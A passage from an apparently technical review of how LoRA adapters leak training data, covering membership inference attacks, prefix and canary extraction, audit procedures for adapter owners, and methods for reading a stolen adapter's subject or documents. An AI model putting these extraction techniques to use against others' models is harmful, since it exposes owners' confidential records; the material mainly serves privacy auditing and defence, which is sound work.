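P is the total size of the increases, N is the total size of the decreases, and the score is P/N. If a short text has four error positions with changes of +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, then P is 0.9, N is 0.3 and the score is 3. Because the score is a ratio, a text full of rare words, where every change tends to be large, gets no advantage over a plainer one.

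Ilić and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama-2 adapter trained on AG News. At error positions, training raised the correct token's rank 56.4% of the time for members and 47.7% for non-members. At other positions, the figures were 15.1% and 13.1%.

Each of the main EZ-MIA experiments used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all 128 tokens long. Training ran for up to three epochs, and the experiments used the version with the lowest validation loss. In the headline result, from full fine-tuning of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA found 14.0% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while SPV-MIA, the best earlier test, found 1.8%. The LoRA results, all at rank 16, vary widely.

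| Model and training | Data | AUC | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | XSum news | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, LoRA | XSum news | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, LoRA | XSum news | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, full fine-tuning | XSum news | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
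| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | XSum news | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | Wikipedia | 0.771 | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | AG News | 0.961 | 46.7% | 14.6% |

LoRA leaked much less than full fine-tuning in every direct comparison. Some of the gap may come from using the same learning rate for both methods. The rate was ordinary for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, so it may have increased memorisation in the fully fine-tuned models. Even so, EZ-MIA identified about one in seven of the AG News examples used to train a Llama-2 adapter, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while SPV-MIA identified 1.6%.

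The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Ran and colleagues kept the adapter's number of parameters roughly constant and found that leakage rose with model size up to about one billion parameters, then fell. Ilić and colleagues kept the rank constant, so their larger models also had larger adapters, and leakage on XSum rose from the smallest model to the larger ones. They also tested adapters on Qwen3-14B, a larger model than most in this literature. There, EZ-MIA's AUC was 0.871 on the Enron emails, 0.721 on medical abstracts and 0.792 on German web text, and it found between 3.4% and 7.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it found 46.4% of the medical abstracts. The choice of model and data therefore matters at least as much as size, so an owner cannot rely on published leakage rates to know how much their own adapter leaks.

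EZ-MIA is also less reliable when texts differ in length. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, while the members it missed were longer than average. Anyone testing real documents should set the threshold using non-members of similar length.

### Jargon, windows and hints

Calibration corrects for how hard a text was for the base model, but not for what the adapter learned about the subject in general. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 texts in the style of online lessons. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned model's average loss per token was 0.393 lower on members and 0.331 lower on non-members from the same source. So about five-sixths of the improvement on training texts also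 appeared on texts it was not fine-tuned on.

Most of the very large improvements were on specialist terms that occur throughout the dataset. A compartment's adapter would probably do the same for a project's code name, making it far more likely in any document about the project. A few such tokens could dominate a document's average.

Chen and colleagues limit the influence of these tokens by counting votes. They slide a window of a few tokens along the text and compare the total loss inside it under the two models. Each window where the base model's loss is higher counts as one vote for membership, regardless of the size of the difference. They repeat this with several window sizes and average the share of votes. Across eleven datasets, the method had an average AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the strongest earlier test.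 These results are for fine-tuned models and cannot be assumed to apply to LoRA adapters.

Another test needs no base model. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, start from the fact that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. They took a model fine-tuned on medical questions and answers and briefly trained it on a mixture of texts from its training data (members) and other texts (non-members). The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on members and 0.368 on non-members.

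An attacker with only query access cannot train the model further, so Lu and colleagues imitate the extra training with a hint in the prompt. The hint is a similar question and answer from a public dataset, or a variant of the candidate text itself, such as a copy with some words masked. The attacker tries several hints, measures how much each one raises the probability of the candidate answer, and keeps the largest gain. A small gain suggests that the candidate was in the training data.

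On LoRA adapters, the method had an AUC of 0.802 at rank 32 and 0.813 at rank 64 when it used hints from public data. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 5.8% and 9.2% of members, respectively. Lu and colleagues also adapted the method to services that return only text, using a second model to estimate the missing probabilities. This version had an AUC of 0.914 on the medical data when it used variants of the candidate as hints. An adapter would probably leak less, because Lu and colleagues fully fine-tuned their models unless they stated otherwise. The result still suggests that hiding token probabilities is weak protection against an attacker with a credential.

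### Why an earlier study found LoRA safe

Wen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Last One Standing* that data used for LoRA fine-tuning was invulnerable to membership inference. Ran and colleagues point out that this conclusion was based on one attack, a version of the likelihood ratio method.

The choice of attack can change an auditor's conclusion about the same adapter. On the Llama-2 adapter that Ilić and colleagues trained on AG News, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.639, the loss alone 0.691, the loss calibrated by the base model 0.844 and EZ-MIA 0.961. An auditor who used only Min-K%++ would have reported a modest risk. Min-K%++ had been the best test for Ran and colleagues but was the weakest of these four. This is another reason to run several tests, since a low score from one attack shows only that this attack failed.

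The amount of overfitting also matters. An adapter trained for one or two epochs on a large dataset may leave little for any test to detect, while the same adapter after ten epochs can be almost completely exposed. Ran and colleagues criticize SPV-MIA because its good published results came from models trained for ten epochs, on which simpler tests would have done about as well.

Some results still support the view that LoRA protects its training data. Even EZ-MIA barely beat guessing on the GPT-2 adapter trained on XSum. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The AUC was 0.850 after full fine-tuning, 0.638 with LoRA at rank 1,024 and only 0.528 at rank 256. Ran and colleagues reached 0.775 at rank 4, so a low rank is neither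 necessary nor sufficient for a low score. LoRA usually leaks less membership information than full fine-tuning, but the owner has to measure how much less.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a thief has 10,000 candidate documents, 100 of which were in the adapter's training data. A test that detects 14% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag 14 of these 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, for a total of about 24 flagged documents. It will miss the other 86 members. At the 4.3% detection rate measured on XSum with LoRA, the test would flag about 14 documents, of which about 4 would be members.

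A thief who accepts a higher false-positive rate finds more members, but each positive result is less reliable. With the AG News adapter's detection rate of 46.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, the thief would flag about 47 members and 99 non-members.

A positive result from the same test is much more convincing when the thief already has good reason to suspect that a document was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.14/0.001, or 140. If the thief thinks there is an even chance that a leaked memo is genuine, a positive result raises the probability to about 99%. A negative result lowers it only to about 46%, because the test misses most members. The owner therefore cannot rely on a negative result to discredit a genuine leak.

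A thief can also combine results. Suppose a competitor tests 20 published papers on one drug. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%, if all 20 were in the training data, and about 2% if none were. These figures assume that the results are independent, which papers on one subject may not be. They also assume that the false-positive rate is still 0.1% for papers on a subject well covered in the adapter's training data, and the experiments on jargon give reason to doubt that.

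The thief has to set the threshold without knowing which documents were in the training data, which requires a large set of similar documents that certainly were not. Even with 10,000 of them, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on only the ten highest scores. The owner can get such a set more easily by holding back some of the compartment's documents from training.

The held-back documents should come from the same compartment as the training documents. Jayaraman and colleagues' audit compares documents from different compartments. This could make it a misleading measure of membership leakage, because a test can do well just by recognising the subject. Lu and colleagues check for this kind of error with a classifier that uses only the words in each document, without querying the model. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, so the members and non-members in their data were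 hard to tell apart by vocabulary. If an owner's classifier scores well above 0.5, the two sets differ in some way unrelated to training.

### Less training data, more leakage

Splitting secrets into compartments gives each adapter fewer documents. Ilić and colleagues measured how training-set size affects membership detection by training LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B with different amounts of Wikipedia text. EZ-MIA's AUC rose by 0.073 with each fivefold cut in the data, from 0.724 with 250,000 training texts to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.870 with 10,000. If an organisation divided 250,000 such texts equally among 25 compartment adapters, membership in each would be considerably easier to detect than in one pooled adapter. Many compartments will have far fewer than 10,000 documents, which is below the range of this experiment.

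Research on other kinds of model mostly points the same way. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions, leakage falls as the training set grows. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found the same general trend in experiments, with exceptions among image datasets. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) found that, in fine-tuned classifiers, the attacker's advantage at a fixed false-positive rate falls as a power of the number of examples per class. A similar rule held for the most exposed records, but protecting those adequately would take a very large dataset. If this carries over to adapters, pooling documents into one adapter would protect unusual documents least, and these may well include the most sensitive ones.

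*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports one contrary result. It trained models of 140 million parameters from scratch on between 50,000 and 10 million examples, and attack success did not rise or fall steadily with dataset size. Those models saw each example only once. Adapters start from a trained model and usually see each document several times, so the Qwen result is the better guide for adapters.

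In *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), every test detected more members as OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, was fine-tuned for more epochs. Even one epoch of full fine-tuning can be enough to create a serious leak. On GPT-2 XL, EZ-MIA detected 54.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after one epoch and 90.2% after three. When Lu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, documents that came late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones.

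If an organisation trained every adapter for the same number of steps, as Back and colleagues did, the adapters for small compartments would leak even more because they would make more passes over their data. Setting the length of training in epochs and stopping when the validation loss stops falling would remove the extra passes, but these adapters would still leak more because their datasets are smaller.

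## Testing whether the secret text can be extracted

Membership inference only confirms that a text the thief already has was in the training data, while data extraction could give them the rest of a memo whose first paragraph leaked, or a named client's account number. Some researchers who tried extraction on LoRA adapters found almost no copied text, while others recovered more than nine in ten of the documents they tested. Much of the difference comes from their methods.

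### Free sampling, known prefixes and canaries

In free sampling, the tester gives the model only the start-of-text marker and lets it generate. The tester repeats this many times and searches the outputs for training text. This imitates a thief who knows nothing about the compartment.

A prefix test gives the model the beginning of a training document, for example its first 50 tokens, and checks whether the model generates the next 50, usually with greedy decoding. The test imitates a thief who has part of a document or can guess how it begins. A question that names a client and asks for the account number works similarly, because it supplies words that preceded the secret in training.

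In a canary test, the tester tries to recover canaries planted in the training data. Because the tester draws each canary at random from a known set of candidates, they can measure partial memorisation even if the model never outputs the canary. They rank all the candidates by the probability the model gives them, and calculate

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) planted the canary "My ID is 34175" ten times. There are 100,000 five-digit numbers, so the canary's exposure can be at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, which it reaches if the model ranks the number first. If the model ranks it 100th, the exposure is 16.6 − 6.6 = 10 bits. A thief who tried the numbers in the model's order would then need 100 guesses, compared with about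 50,000 on average without the model.

A canary that the model has never seen can also rank highly by luck. Its exposure is at least w bits with probability 2^(−w) and averages about 1.4 bits. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) also measured an average of 1.4 bits on canaries outside the training data.

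Ranking every candidate is impractical for a ten-digit number, so the tester can instead rank the canary against a million random candidates. This method cannot measure an exposure above about 20 bits.

### Evidence that LoRA leaks little

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on scientific papers that appeared after GPT-2's release. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention layers, each trained for ten epochs. They then used a plagiarism detector to check 1,000 freely generated samples from each model for word-for-word copying, paraphrase, and passages that condense or expand the same ideas.

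With LoRA, the detector found almost no copying at any model size. On the smallest model, Wang and Li also varied the number of copies of each training text from 1 to 20 while keeping the dataset size constant. At 20 copies, the rate of paraphrase copying passed 50% after full fine-tuning but stayed near zero with LoRA.

A looser measure gave a similar result. Wang and Li turned each sample into a vector that represents its meaning and compared it with the closest training text, counting a similarity above 0.8 as strong. Even with 20 copies, the most common scores for the LoRA models were around 0.4 to 0.5, and the vast majority of samples stayed below 0.8. For Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on patient-doctor conversations, fewer than five samples scored above 0.8.

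Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, ran a prefix test on more sensitive material. They mixed 1,304 medical records about 296 patients into medical question-and-answer datasets, and included 30% of the records ten times each. After training, they gave the models between 10 and 500 tokens of a record and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the record.

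Their main experiments used federated learning, where several organisations train a model together by exchanging updates to its weights instead of their data. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also reduced memorisation in ordinary training on pooled data, including on a model with 70 billion parameters, which makes this one of the few results for models above the usual size range. But LoRA did not remove the leak, since even the lowest score after fine-tuning on pooled data was more than ten times the score before it.

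Das and colleagues compared LoRA with differentially private training, which guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the result. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on simulated customer-service chats and invented student biographies. They measured the exposure of their canary and the loss on just the sensitive tokens, such as names and order numbers. On the customer-service chats, LoRA protected this information about as well as private training did for most of the 50 epochs.

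One proposed explanation is that LoRA protects a record by forcing its contribution to each update into a small number of dimensions. The proof shows only that this cannot make a record's influence on an update larger than in full fine-tuning, not that the influence is small. LoRA offers no guarantee like differential privacy's. In the experiments, its advantage also faded as training continued, especially in the larger models.

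### Evidence that LoRA can leak almost everything

The highest extraction rates come from Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. The paper is mainly about a defence, but it first measures leakage without it. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on 150 documents at a time, with eight copies of each document and six epochs, so the model saw each document 48 times. When given the first 50 tokens of a document, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 91% of medical abstracts, 93% of financial news articles and 92% of machine-learning abstracts.

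These documents were public, so the base model may already have seen some of them. Invented records provide cleaner evidence. Zhang and colleagues made up 100 customers, each with an email address, a phone number and an account ID, and mixed their records into a training set of 1,000 maths problems. After six epochs, they asked the model for each customer's details.

| Copies of each record | Times seen in training | All three details recovered | Email address recovered |
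|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 18 | 77% | 86% |
| 8 | 48 | 100% | 100% |

The wording of the request hardly mattered. With three copies of each record, requests recovered 77% to 79% of the full records whether they used the training format, rephrased it, or asked for everything stored about the customer. Requests for the email address alone recovered 87% of the addresses. A thief therefore needs the customer's name but not the original prompt.

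Segal and colleagues, who also designed *DOMBA*, attacked a similar dataset called Names2IDs, which pairs invented names with ten-digit numbers. The attacker enters a name followed by "ID:", adds the model's next token to the prompt, and repeats until the number is complete. Each query needs only a one-token reply, so limiting the length of answers would not stop the attack. The attack recovered 73% of the numbers in full from an unprotected Llama-2-7B after 50 epochs. They report their LoRA experiments separately, so the 73% is not a leakage rate for adapters. The closest LoRA equivalent is the experiment with customer records.

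Users sometimes include passwords in messages to customer support. To test whether these can be extracted, *Leaking LoRa* (Marinelli and Eckhoff, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a model on support data and passwords from RockYou, a well-known list of leaked passwords, and recovered 37 of the first 200. The usual version of the list begins with the most common passwords, such as "123456", and a model might produce some of these without learning them in fine-tuning, so the result may overstate the leakage. Random passwords would make a better test, with the base model as a control.

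Marinelli and Eckhoff also traced the password information to a few layers and edited the model to remove it. The number of recovered passwords then fell from 37 to 0. This does not prove that the edited model contained no trace of the passwords, because a thief with the weights could try other prompts.

### Why the results disagree

Repetition makes a large difference within a single experiment, as the customer records show, but it does not explain why the studies disagree. Wang and Li's smallest model was trained on some texts 200 times (20 copies over ten epochs), and free sampling still produced almost no copied text. Zhang and colleagues recovered over 90% of the documents that their model was trained on 48 times.

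A more important difference is the prompt. The probability that a model generates a whole document in free sampling is

P(document) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening).

A prefix test measures only the second term. Suppose an adapter recites the rest of a document 90% of the time once it has the opening, but generates that opening only once in a million free samples. A prefix test would detect the leak immediately, while 1,000 free samples would produce 0.0009 copies on average. The gap is probably wider for an adapter trained on questions and answers, because it learned to give the secret after a question, and free sampling doesn't supply one. Wang and Li caution that more advanced attacks might extract more than theirs did.

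LoRA does not always leak, even with prefixes. Bossy and colleagues trained adapters of different ranks on all layers of Llama 3.2 3B, using ordinary training on pooled data. The parameter counts below come from the LoRA size formula. A close match is a continuation that shares most of its word sequences with the original.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Exact matches, 1 copy | Exact matches, 10 copies | Close matches, 10 copies |
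|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 million | 0.03% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.05% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 97 million | 0.3% | 21.1% | 37.9% |
| 128 | 195 million | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 389 million | 0.6% | 49.0% | 58.1% |
| 1,024 | 1.6 billion | 0.6% | 49.8% | 62.3% |

As rank increased from 16 to 64, the rate of exact copying rose about 70-fold for records with ten copies, while accuracy on medical questions stayed at 51%. An owner who chooses a higher rank to be safe may therefore get an adapter that leaks much more and is no more useful.

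The low-rank adapters probably had enough space for the records. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-4 adapter could hold about 12 million bits, or 3 million tokens at 4 bits each. That is more than 7,000 tokens for each of the roughly 390 records that had ten copies. Slower learning is a more likely explanation for the protection, in which case longer training would reduce it. This would fit Das and colleagues' finding that LoRA's advantage fades over time.

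Leakage may also depend on the rest of the training data. Bossy and colleagues hid their records among medical questions and answers, and chose the learning rate that worked best on held-out data. The adapter in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was trained only on the documents they tested. A compartment adapter is more like Zhang's, because its owner trains it only on the compartment's documents. No experiment has separated this effect from the others, but it is a reason to expect more leakage from a compartment adapter than from the rank-16 adapter in the table.

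The choice of layers could also help explain Wang and Li's result. They adapted only the attention layers, which in other experiments stored less per parameter and revealed less about training-set membership than MLP layers. If their adapter for the smallest GPT-2 changed the matrix that produces queries, keys and values, it had about 600,000 parameters. At the 0.5 to 2 bits per parameter measured for attention adapters, it could hold about 150 to 600 of the 512-token training texts, which is a small amount but enough to make some copying possible.

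Bossy and colleagues favour model size as the explanation. In their ordinary training runs, larger models memorised more, and they suggest that GPT-2 may be too small for LoRA to produce much memorisation. Other evidence also supports an effect of size. Tan and colleagues' rank-4 adapter on a model of half a billion parameters had about a one in six chance of giving an eight-digit identifier after 48 repetitions, while the adapter on Qwen2.5-7B gave every customer's full details after the same number. But size alone cannot explain the low scores that Wang and Li found for Llama 3.1 8B, which free sampling may have kept low. LoRA also reduced memorisation much less on Mistral 7B than on Llama 2 7B, although the models are the same size, so an owner should test on the base model they use.

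The arrangement of training examples may also matter. Training software often joins several short examples into one long sequence to save computing time, so the beginning of a document often follows unrelated text instead of the marker that opens a new text. A model trained this way might rarely begin a training document in free sampling but still recite it when given a prefix. Wang and Li did not vary the arrangement, so its effect on their result is unknown.

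The choice of similarity measure probably explains less, because Wang and Li found little copying even with measures looser than exact matching. Within a single test, though, a strict measure can still miss a leak. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, eight attempts on each of 145 training sequences produced no exact copy, but for 54% of the sequences the output shared at least half its tokens with the original. Close matches are also much more common than exact ones in the rank table.

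Measures that compare whole passages work poorly for short secrets. A generated letter could match a training letter except for the account number and score almost 1. Another could give the right account number in a different kind of letter and score 0.4. Das and colleagues measure sensitive tokens separately for a similar reason. If training reduces the loss on an eight-token account number by 2 nats per token, the average loss over a 500-token letter falls by only 0.03 nats per token.

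Conclusions about fine-tuning depended on the test even before researchers studied memorisation in LoRA. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, training only the model's last layer, and bottleneck adapters, an older design that inserts small extra layers between the existing ones. According to Wang and Li, the study measured membership inference and canary exposure. Training only the last layer leaked the most, while full fine-tuning and bottleneck adapters leaked similar, smaller amounts. When Wang and Li trained only the last few layers, free sampling found almost no copying. So the approach that leaked most on one kind of test appeared nearly safe on another, although the models and the exact layers also differed. The 2022 result also does not support the idea that an adapter leaks less than full fine-tuning just because it is small.

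These studies differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show exactly how much each cause contributes. The prompt and the adapter's rank have the clearest effects, and the number of repetitions has a strong effect once the prompt is right.

### A test for one compartment adapter

The owner should first decide what the adapter is supposed to reveal. A recitation adapter is trained to output the text of documents, so a cleared user who asks for a client's account number may be meant to get it. A behavioural adapter is trained only on answers that the documents shaped, for example to apply a confidential pricing policy without stating it. A behavioural adapter has failed if a test recovers document text from it. Text recovered from a recitation adapter shows how much a thief would get, but it is a failure only if it includes secrets that users never need, such as passwords and encryption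 keys.

The canaries should look like the compartment's real secrets. If its files contain account numbers, project code names and passwords, the owner should make up some of each, drawing them at random from a known set of candidates and attaching them to invented clients or projects. The owner should also make a control group the same way and leave it out of training, to measure how often the model gets a secret right by luck.

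The number of copies of each canary should match how often real secrets appear. A reasonable start is 100 canaries with one copy each, 100 with three and 100 with eight, plus a group with as many copies as the most repeated real secret. The first three groups require 1,200 entries. At 20 tokens each, they add 24,000 tokens, or about 2% of a million-token compartment. A small compartment needs fewer canaries, because too many could change how the adapter trains.

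The canaries must also go through the same preparation as the real documents. If the owner adds questions and answers, summaries, and rewritten versions, as Back and colleagues did, a number that appears once in a document could appear ten times in the training data, and counting copies only in the original files would underestimate the risk.

After training with the settings planned for release, the owner should try several kinds of prompt on each canary:

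- the text that came before it in training, at lengths from 10 to 500 tokens
- the original training question, if there was one
- the same question in different words
- a request for everything known about the invented client or project
- a request for the secret alone

Greedy decoding is enough for a first attempt, and several random samples for each prompt should follow. The owner should then calculate each canary's exposure with the adapter attached and with the base model alone. They should also run the prefix test on real documents from the compartment and on documents held back from training. The held-back documents show how much text the model can complete just because the wording is standard.

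For a behavioural adapter, the owner should stop the release if any prompt recovers a planted canary in full and the control group shows that luck is an unlikely explanation. The same applies to a recitation adapter if the canary represents a kind of secret that users never need. If prompts recover only canaries with eight copies, the owner can remove the extra copies of repeated secrets from the documents, retrain and test again. If prompts recover canaries with a single copy, removing repetitions will not be enough.

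High exposure should also stop a release, even if no canary is extracted. If canaries that imitate an eight-digit account number (26.4 bits) reach an exposure of 20 bits, the remaining 6.4 bits amount to about 85 guesses. A thief who can check guesses against a leaked payment file could try them all, though perhaps not one who faces a login page that locks after five attempts. For a behavioural adapter, average exposure clearly above the control group's 1.4 bits is a warning, because it shows that the adapter has stored something about the canaries.

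An adapter can still leak secrets even if a test recovers no canaries. Zhang and colleagues show that if N independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 100 canaries this is about 3%, so a compartment with 10,000 similar secrets could still leak up to about 300 of them. The limit applies only to the prompts the owner tried, and several prompts for the same canary do not count as independent attempts.

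Free sampling is worth running because it takes little compute and any copied secret it finds is a serious warning. Finding nothing is only weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 samples contain no copies, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance that any one sample contains a copy. This test would miss a document that appears once in 10,000 samples about nine times out of ten, but a thief who drew a million samples from a stolen adapter could expect 100 copies of it.

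More samples do not always help the owner either. Wang and Li used common settings for generating readable text, which limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens, and further to the most probable ones that together made up 90% of the probability. With these settings, a document that begins with an unusual code name may never appear, however many samples the owner draws, but a thief who has heard the code name can type it in as the prompt.

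## Reading an adapter without knowing what it contains

The tests described so far start from something the attacker already has, such as a suspected document, a client's name or the opening of a memo. A thief who copies an adapter from a server may have none of these, and may not even know which group the adapter belongs to.

A thief who doesn't know what secrets a model holds can analyze a separate adapter file more easily than a fully fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, the thief has to find the base model and subtract its weights to isolate what the confidential documents changed. An adapter file contains only those changes, so the thief can skip that step.

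However, much of the correction has little to do with the particular documents. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar et al., 2026) studied adapters that hold "skills", short documents that tell a language model how to do one kind of task. The corrections for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average of all the adapters left 11.6% of each correction's energy (the sum of its squared entries). A single network generated all of these adapters, so separately trained ones may have less in common.

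The small remainder contained most of the useful signal. Swadha and colleagues translated its main directions into words from the model's vocabulary. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%. A thief can therefore read an adapter better after taking the whole store, by using the other adapters to work out what to subtract.

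An attacker may want to learn a compartment's subject, recover its documents or use the skills it teaches. These goals need different methods, and an adapter that protects against one may not protect against the others.

### Identifying the subject

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether a simple classifier could identify the kind of text an adapter was trained on. Rane trained 36 adapters for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 18 public datasets on medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. All but one of the adapters were trained on the same number of tokens, so that the classifier could not use dataset size to infer the subject. Rane then tested whether the classifier could identify the domain of adapters trained on a dataset it had never seen, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

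The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics about the adapter's weights, 61% using activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text), and 64% using the model's written answers. For the activation and answer tests, Rane used 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine", that contained no hint of the domain. With only 18 datasets, the results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the weights runs from 19% to 64%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing, while the intervals for activations and answers both start at 42%.

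The low score for the weights may reflect the statistics Rane chose, which described the size of the correction in each layer but not its direction. These statistics also depended on the adapter's rank. A classifier trained on rank-16 adapters labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, although only one was.

Recognising a specific dataset was much easier. Once the classifier had seen adapters trained on a dataset, it identified another adapter from the same dataset every time from the weights alone, even when Rane drew a fresh sample of texts. A thief who suspects a few possible sources could train an adapter on each and compare them with the stolen one. But Rane used the same training settings throughout, whereas a thief would have to guess the owner's settings.

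*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of the correction as well as its size. Different pairs of matrices can produce the same correction. For example, doubling every number in a column of B and halving every number in the matching row of A leaves BA unchanged, but a classifier given the raw numbers would get two different inputs. W2T therefore rewrites each correction in a standard form, as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. A neural network trained on labelled adapters then uses these components to predict what was in an adapter's training data.

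Han and colleagues tested W2T on adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and for Llama-3.2-3B. W2T predicted the facial features in an image adapter's training photographs with an AUC of 0.90, the traits of birds with an AUC of 0.74, and the emotions expressed in a language adapter's training texts with an AUC of 0.61. A plain network that read the raw matrices scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Removing the ambiguity therefore helped a lot, but the result for text was still weak.

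A thief who has candidate documents can do much better. Swadha and colleagues trained a small network to match adapters with the documents they came from, using 10,500 pairs. For each of 37 test adapters, the network picked the right document out of 237 candidates, without running the model. A thief with a collection of leaked files could use this method like membership inference on whole documents.

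Someone who can run the adapter can find its subject without starting from a list of candidates. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so the average difference showed a bias that the fine-tuned model carried into every context.

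They converted this average difference into the words it made most likely, and separately added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model generated text. With the second method, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the start of a cake-baking manual. The text was similar to the training data, even though the prompt did not mention baking.

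Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent, a language model that could also question both versions of the model, and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. A second language model graded the description. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, some of them above the usual size range. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models with five questions. A similar agent without the activation results did so for 39% with 50 questions. The first agent gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only ask questions.

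The traces depended on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, on average the agents no longer identified the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A compartment adapter's training data is closer to the narrow kind.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that copes better with mixed data. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a context x, the change is

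Δ(v, x) = logit of v after fine-tuning − logit of v before fine-tuning.

Diff Mining lists the tokens whose scores increase most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, usually the top 100, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. The method can detect a code name whose score has risen everywhere, even if the name is still too improbable for the model to write. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture that Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

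A harder test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to hide them. A single pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which corresponded to the belief that automated graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The token indicates the subject but not the belief itself, so an investigator would still have to question the model.

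The results also depend on the choice of texts. Spanish or multilingual texts brought up tokens for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. A thief who has a rough idea of a compartment's subject could therefore learn more by using texts on that subject.

Kocher and colleagues could also separate subjects learned together. In a model fine-tuned on both cake baking and Python code comments, they grouped tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group was mostly about baking and another about code. Pooling several compartments into one adapter may therefore not hide their separate subjects, although this test covered only one model with two very different subjects.

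### Recovering the text

Knowing that a compartment concerns a certain drug may be valuable, but its documents are usually more valuable. Swadha and colleagues tried to reconstruct each of 37 held-out skill documents from its adapter, which had rank 8 and ran on Qwen3-8B. Before the test, they listed each document's key instructions. A judge model then checked which of them the reconstruction stated, counting a partial match as half.

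The study compared three kinds of reader, two of which do not run the adapter. The soft-prompt writer uses a neural network trained to convert the adapter's numbers into an input from which a language model writes the document. The instruction writer works from the words that the adapter's directions point to and from similar lines retrieved from a bank of about 209,000 lines from other documents.

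The Executing Writer runs the unknown adapter on the base model, with a second, rank-16 adapter added on top. Swadha and colleagues train this second adapter on about 11,000 other skills, each with a known document and an adapter made from it, until the combined model writes the document when asked for it. They then replace the known adapter with the unknown one and make the same request. One version gets only this request, while another also gets the words and retrieved lines.

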